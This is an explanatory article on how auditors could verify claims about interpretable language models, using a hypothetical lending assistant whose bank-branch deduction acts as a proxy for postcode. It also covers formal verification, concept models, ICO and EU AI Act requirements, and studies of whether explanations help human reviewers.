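Random removals take less computation. If each head is absent from half the runs, "ambulance" gets its 3 points in every run with A and in half of the runs without A, where it therefore averages 1.5. The difference of 1.5 reveals A's role without anyone having to guess which pair to remove. Adding up the heads' separate influences still can't fully describe the arrangement, because either head alone contributes 3 points and the two together also contribute 3.

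Backups matter for localist LLMs because the last layer's attention may only repeat information that earlier layers have already passed on. In the three-layer example, "lifting" could receive the chest-pain signal directly in the first layer and again through "heavy" in the last. If either route alone were enough to make "ambulance" the top word, blocking the last layer's attention would not change the answer. An auditor might then wrongly conclude that chest pain had not affected the answer.

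### Two explanations that pass the same tests

The two heads also show why an explanation need not be unique. "Ambulance" gets its 3 points whether we keep only head A or only head B, so "the answer comes from A" and "the answer comes from B" both pass the second test perfectly. A record of the ordinary run supports the first explanation, since B was idle, but if the heads had contributed 1.5 points each, the record would not favour either one.

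Labels can be just as hard to separate. Suppose a component passes all five tests under the label "chest pain", but chest pain was the only emergency in the test messages. The component would also have passed under the label "any emergency", and more messages of the same kind won't distinguish the two. The auditor needs a message that the component should respond to under one label but not the other, such as one from a user whose face has started to droop on one side. If the component responds, "chest pain" was too narrow.

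Guide Labs cites Méloux and colleagues (2025) for the general point that explanations made after training are not identifiable, meaning that more than one explanation fits the evidence. Fixing the list of concepts in advance, as the company did for Steerling, determines which quantities an explanation will use but not how much each one contributes, because one could move half of a concept's contribution into the residual part without changing any word's score.

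How much the choice of label matters depends on what the auditor plans to do. If the labels "chest pain" and "any emergency" both predict that suppressing the component would stop the chatbot from recommending an ambulance, either is good enough for deciding not to suppress it. But the two labels lead to different predictions about whether the chatbot will recognize a stroke, and a hospital would need to find out which is right before relying on the chatbot.

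## What an auditor would need in order to verify the claims

Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess written loan applications, and its policy forbids the model from using an applicant's postcode, which can reveal a lot about ethnicity. The vendor says an auditor can check this because the model's components are labelled. That assurance could cover at least five claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

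| Claim | In the lending case | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The output came from these components | "Existing debt" caused this refusal | Removal and swap tests on this application, compared with random components |
| The model followed this rule | It lent to nobody whose debts exceeded 40% of income | The applications and the decisions |
| The model did not use this information | Postcode had no effect | Swapped postcodes, and a search for other details that reveal the postcode |
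| Changing this rule changes only the intended behaviour | Lowering the limit to 35% affects only people between 35% and 40% | Decisions by the old and new versions on the same applications |
| The property holds for all inputs | No possible application exists in which postcode matters | A proof, or code that makes a violation impossible |

An auditor can check the second claim without looking inside the model, by comparing each decision with the applicant's debts. The bank can also enforce the limit with a line of ordinary code that runs after the model.

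To verify the fourth claim, an auditor would need two versions of the model, one from before the rule change and one from after. Suppose that 600 of 10,000 past applicants had debts between 35% and 40% of their income. Lowering the limit from 40% to 35% should change decisions only among those 600. If 47 of the other 9,400 decisions also change, the new rule has side effects. In *Localist LLMs*, Diederich says that rule changes in localist mode lead to predictable changes in the model's representations, but he has not published such a comparison.

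### One refusal, examined three ways

Suppose the lending assistant gives applicants 6 points if their income and debts are good and 4 if they aren't, subtracts 2 points if they bank at the North Road branch, and approves applications with at least 5 points. It doesn't use the postcode. An applicant with good finances who banks at North Road gets 4 points, so the assistant refuses the loan.

For a refused loan application, a log of active components might list +6 for "finances", −2 for "banking history" and 0 for "postcode". If the log is accurate, it shows what each component contributed to the refusal. An auditor might well accept this explanation, since lenders have legitimate reasons to consider someone's banking history.

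For an intervention test, the auditor changes only the postcode, from North to South, and runs the assistant again. The score is still 4, so the postcode had no effect on this decision. The auditor could repeat the swap on 1,000 randomly chosen applications. If no decision changed, the true rate of changes could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or 300 decisions in 100,000 applications.

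In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants from each area, half of each group have good finances. Regardless of their finances, 90% of applicants from the North and 10% of those from the South bank at North Road. The assistant approves 450 applicants from the South and 50 from the North. Without the deduction for North Road, it would approve 500 from each.

The log and the postcode swap both show no problem because the branch carries nearly the same information as the postcode. Two more checks would reveal this. If the auditor changes the name of the branch, the decision changes for every applicant with good finances. The auditor can also try to guess each applicant's area from the "banking history" score alone, and will be right 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

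The bank still has to decide whether its policy forbids this. "Must not use postcode" could mean that the postcode has no effect when everything else stays the same, which is the version of fairness Bollig's example suggests. It could also mean that nothing may serve as a substitute for the postcode, but this is hard to apply strictly because income also differs between areas. A more practical policy would list the information the assistant may use, in this case income and debts. The auditor could then test the claim that decisions depend only on these by changing everything else.

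A proof also depends on which claim the auditor chooses. An auditor could prove that changing the postcode never changes this assistant's decision, even though the assistant approves nine times as many people from the South. An attempt to prove that the decision depends only on income and debts would fail, because two applicants with the same finances but different branches can get different decisions. Those two applicants would show the auditor that the branch affects the decision.

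The bank can guarantee the first statement without analysing the network. A short program can delete the postcode from each application before the model receives it. This works whatever the model has learned, but the program removes only text that it recognizes as a postcode, so it would miss a phrase like "I live by the docks".

### Rare cases and proofs

Proofs are most useful where a problem is too rare or too confined for tests to find. Suppose that the assistant also contains this neuron, and that any value above zero counts against the applicant:

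neuron = max(0, p + d − 9)

Here p is 1 for a North postcode and 0 for a South one, and d is the applicant's debts in thousands of pounds. For debts of up to £8,000, the neuron's value is 0 for both postcodes. At £9,000, it is 1 for the North and 0 for the South. An auditor who swapped postcodes only for applicants with debts of up to £8,000 would find no difference, however many tests they ran.

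For debts between 0 and £8,000, the proof takes one line, because p + d − 9 can't exceed 1 + 8 − 9 = 0. If the range extends to £10,000, the proof fails, and the auditor needs to examine the case where it fails.

Understanding how a network works can make a proof much shorter. Bollig's first small network, which always returns the larger of two numbers, computes

output = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂)

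The last two terms combine to give x₂, whether it is positive or negative. The first term adds the amount by which x₁ exceeds x₂, or nothing if it doesn't. This reasoning covers every pair of numbers. Someone who didn't understand the neurons could still check the network by considering each combination of on and off neurons, but the number of combinations grows from 8 for three neurons to about 10¹⁵ for 50.

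A similar account of a language model's mechanism could shorten proofs about the model. But researchers have only approximate accounts, and a proof must bound the error from everything an account leaves out. If an error of at most 0.01 could double in each of 12 layers, the proof could guarantee only that the final error is below 41, which is too loose to be useful even if the real error is tiny.

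### How far formal verification of transformers reaches

For networks with a fixed number of inputs, an algorithm can in principle settle standard questions of this kind, and researchers hold a yearly competition for such tools. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. For transformers that accept texts of any length, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly for every transformer. Limiting the length makes the number of texts finite, but this hardly helps, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens.

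Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, worked instead with short programs in a language called C-RASP, whose main operation is to count how often something has occurred so far in a text. Other researchers have conjectured that C-RASP can express every task that transformers can learn on short texts and then perform on longer ones. For example, a C-RASP program can check whether brackets balance. It counts the opening and closing brackets, records a violation if the closing brackets ever outnumber the opening ones, and accepts the text if there are no violations and the final counts are equal.

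Jiang and colleagues translate each program into Lustre, a language for embedded systems, and pass it to a model checker called Kind2. If Kind2 reaches an answer, it either proves the property being checked or returns a text that violates it. They can prove this way that two programs accept exactly the same texts, or that one accepts only texts the other accepts.

This method would suit the postcode rule. An auditor could copy a program P that approves or refuses applications, and change the copy, P′, to treat every postcode as the same. If P and P′ approve exactly the same applications, no postcode can change a decision. That result wouldn't rule out the North Road deduction, which both programs would apply.

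Jiang and colleagues used the checker to guide an automatic search for programs. In one task, the search had to find a smaller program equivalent to a given one. It did so for 15 of 18 test languages within the 300-second limit, and checking took 10 to 91 seconds in each successful case. In another task, which is closer to what a bank would want, the search had to find a program that fit a set of labelled examples without breaking a stated rule. It succeeded for 11 of the 18 languages.

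Their results also show why passing a test doesn't prove a program correct. For one language, a program learned from examples alone was right on all of the roughly 200 test texts but wrong on about 2 of the 800 texts it had learned from.

These programs are far simpler than a lending assistant, and the search builds them directly from examples. Existing methods can translate only a class of idealized transformers into C-RASP, so a proof about one of these programs doesn't apply to a trained language model that behaves similarly. Even for C-RASP, some basic questions are undecidable, such as whether a program accepts a trivial language. Jiang and colleagues also leave robustness to future work. For images, robustness means that small changes to the input don't change the answer, but nobody has settled what counts as a small change to a text.

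Diederich claims that localist LLMs make formal verification possible, and that regulators can understand a model's interpretability by inspecting its blocks and locality schedule, without examining individual predictions. An auditor would also have to measure how much attention between blocks remained after training, because the schedule specifies only how heavily training penalized it. His theorem doesn't remove the need for this measurement, since it assumes the margin that produces concentrated attention.

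### What a concept model can guarantee

Proofs are easier for the last step of a model that computes its output from concepts. Kenny and Shah (2024), in *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability*, built such a model to classify written statements about car accidents by whether the insured driver was liable, partly liable or not liable. They started from BERT and added eight concepts that a domain expert had defined, such as "claimant took defensive action".

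The expert also decided whether each concept should count for or against each verdict. Training could change the size of each concept's weights but not their signs. A higher score for "insured driver liable" therefore always raises the model's score for the verdict "liable", whatever the statement says. An auditor can confirm this by reading a short table of weights. A bank could use the same method to guarantee that a higher score for "existing debt" never helps an application, although it would still have to check that the score tracked the applicant's debts.

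One version of the model also encodes each sentence separately and scores each concept by the sentence that best matches it. If an applicant's debts and postcode are in different sentences, changing the postcode can't affect how well the sentence about debts matches "existing debt". The model's structure guarantees this, but the guarantee doesn't apply if both facts are in one sentence.

Processing sentences separately also made the model less accurate. The original BERT model classified 68.7% of the insurance statements correctly, and the version with separate sentences classified 60.8%. A version that read sentences in context reached 66.3%, but it was much worse at recognizing the concepts. On a public set of beer reviews, accuracy fell from 84.2% to 77.4% with separate sentences. Kenny and Shah call this the regulation performance trade-off, and suggest that the loss of accuracy will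 often be acceptable where a bank or insurer couldn't legally use a black box.

### Access to weights, data, labels and code

An auditor who can only send applications to the assistant and read its decisions can still run tests such as swapping postcodes, changing the branch and comparing approval rates between areas. These tests would be enough to discover the problem at North Road. To establish which component was responsible, the auditor must also be able to read and change values inside the model.

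An auditor would need the model's weights and the code that runs them. The auditor should also be able to confirm that the bank uses the same files, for example by comparing their digital fingerprints. For each decision, the bank should keep the input, the output, the model version and any settings that affect the result. In a localist LLM with an adjustable dial, those settings would include the dial and the temperature.

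An auditor with the training data could find that 90% of applicants from the North use one branch, which would be a reason to test the branch before seeing any decisions. The auditor could also check whether past loan officers treated North Road customers worse. If they did, the model may have learned to copy them.

An auditor needs a written definition of each label, with examples of borderline cases. Kenny and Shah paid two companies to mark where their eight concepts appeared in 2,000 statements. The companies chose the same concept and exactly the same words only 2.65% of the time. Agreement rose to 61.2% when Kenny and Shah also counted cases where one marked passage contained the other. The concepts were fairly broad, and people were reading plain descriptions of accidents. An auditor who receives a score for "banking history" with no definition can't tell whether a deduction for using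 a particular branch fits the label or is an error.

Diederich's patent-pending training software is available only on request, and the full code would settle some important questions. His GPT-2 paper defines fidelity as the share of attention "within or between" blocks, as opposed to leakage across boundaries, but attention between blocks also crosses a boundary. The penalty formula also uses a distance between blocks without specifying how that distance grows.

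An auditor would also want to investigate a discrepancy in his results. The first version of the paper gives a perplexity of 14.64 for the quintic schedule with fixed blocks of five tokens. The latest version gives about 49.5, or 6.6 times the baseline, for what seems to be the same design. The models may have differed in some other way, but readers would need the code and training records to find out.

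### Whether the rules require component-level tracing

In its guidance on explaining decisions made with AI, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, says that the standards for justifying credit decisions largely require fully transparent and easily understandable systems. For systems that use social or demographic data, the ICO advises organizations to choose the most interpretable model suited to the task and avoid black boxes.

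A localist LLM would probably not count as interpretable under this guidance. The ICO lists artificial neural networks and random forests as broadly black-box systems, and its examples of interpretable ones include logistic regression and decision trees. It classes attention-based explanations as supplementary tools for explaining a black box. An organization may use a black box if it has considered the risks, has the resources to manage the system responsibly and can explain it well enough for the people affected. The ICO warns that supplementary tools are often imperfect approximations and that relying on them too much may be misleading.

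Readable parts may not be enough for an audit if there are too many of them. The ICO points out that people reason about only a few variables at a time, so even a decision tree becomes much harder to interpret if it grows too large. Steerling's 160 concept entries for each position would raise the same problem unless someone summarized them.

The guidance gives an example very similar to the postcode case. If a credit-risk system uses GPS location data, its records must state what significant feature of the person the data is supposed to indicate. In the North Road case, the bank would have to explain what a customer's choice of branch has to do with repaying a loan. If it had no good answer, it would have found the problem without examining any neurons.

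The ICO also expects a record of every update to the model, including how each version changed and how the changes affected the outputs. This record would contain much of the evidence an auditor needs for the fourth claim in the table. The guidance describes breaking a neural network down into its features, layers and parameters as one way to explain its internal workings, but doesn't require this.

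Some banks and insurers avoid much of the difficulty by making customer-facing decisions with an interpretable model and using an opaque "challenger" only for comparison or to find useful variables. The ICO accepts this if the firms document it properly. But if staff see the challenger's results while making decisions, the challenger has to meet the same standards as the main model.

The EU AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, Article 12 will require these systems to record events automatically, so that providers and deployers can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Article 13 will require providers to make a system transparent enough for the deployer, in this case the bank, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 86 lets the applicant ask the bank for a clear and meaningful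 explanation of the system's role in the decision and the main elements of that decision.

None of these articles mentions neurons, attention weights or concept scores, and neither they nor the ICO's guidance requires component-level tracing. A bank could use such tracing to support an explanation, but a trace alone would probably not count as one. An applicant told that "banking history" contributed −2 points still wouldn't know that the branch was the reason.

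### Whether explanations help people judge outputs

An accurate explanation could still fail to help the loan officer who reads it. Diederich calls human evaluation the "ultimate test" for models in regulated fields. Kenny and Shah tried their concept model with its intended users in a small pilot study.

Eight full-time insurance claims adjusters each classified eight real accident statements and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. For four of the statements, they also saw the model's verdict and the sentence that had most influenced that verdict. Half the adjusters had this help with one set of four statements and half with the other, so differences in difficulty should have balanced out.

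| | With the model's help | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per statement | 110 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Average confidence | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Mistakes, all adjusters together | 1 | 0 |

Kenny and Shah give only weak evidence for their conclusion that people benefited from the model despite its lower accuracy. The difference in average time is smaller than the uncertainty they report for either average. A statistical test found a significant difference between the five adjusters who were faster with help and the three who were slower, but Kenny and Shah had grouped the adjusters by whether they became faster or slower, so the test was almost bound to find a difference.

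The study also couldn't show that explanations improve people's judgement. The adjusters got 63 of 64 answers right, which left almost no room for improvement. The one mistake came from an adjuster who wrongly disagreed with the model. The adjusters also always saw the verdict and the highlighted sentence together, so either one could have affected them, as Kenny and Shah acknowledge.

A more useful study would include many cases in which the model is wrong. Suppose a lending assistant makes the right recommendation on 80 of 100 applications, and a loan officer reviews each one. The officer decides correctly by accepting a correct recommendation or overruling a wrong one.

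| | Correct recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations overruled | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 70 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 84 |
| With an explanation that helps | 76 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 92 |
| With an explanation that only persuades | 80 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 82 |

In these invented results, the persuasive explanation makes officers agree with the assistant more often, but they make more mistakes than officers who see no explanation. The explanation would probably also make them faster and more confident, so a study that measured only speed and confidence could rank the worst condition first.

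The researchers should also show some officers a plausible explanation unrelated to how the model reached its decision. If those officers do as well as the ones who see the real explanation, the content of the real explanation isn't helping. The test cases should include refusals like the one at North Road, where the log is accurate, the label sounds reasonable, and the officer has to notice that something is wrong.
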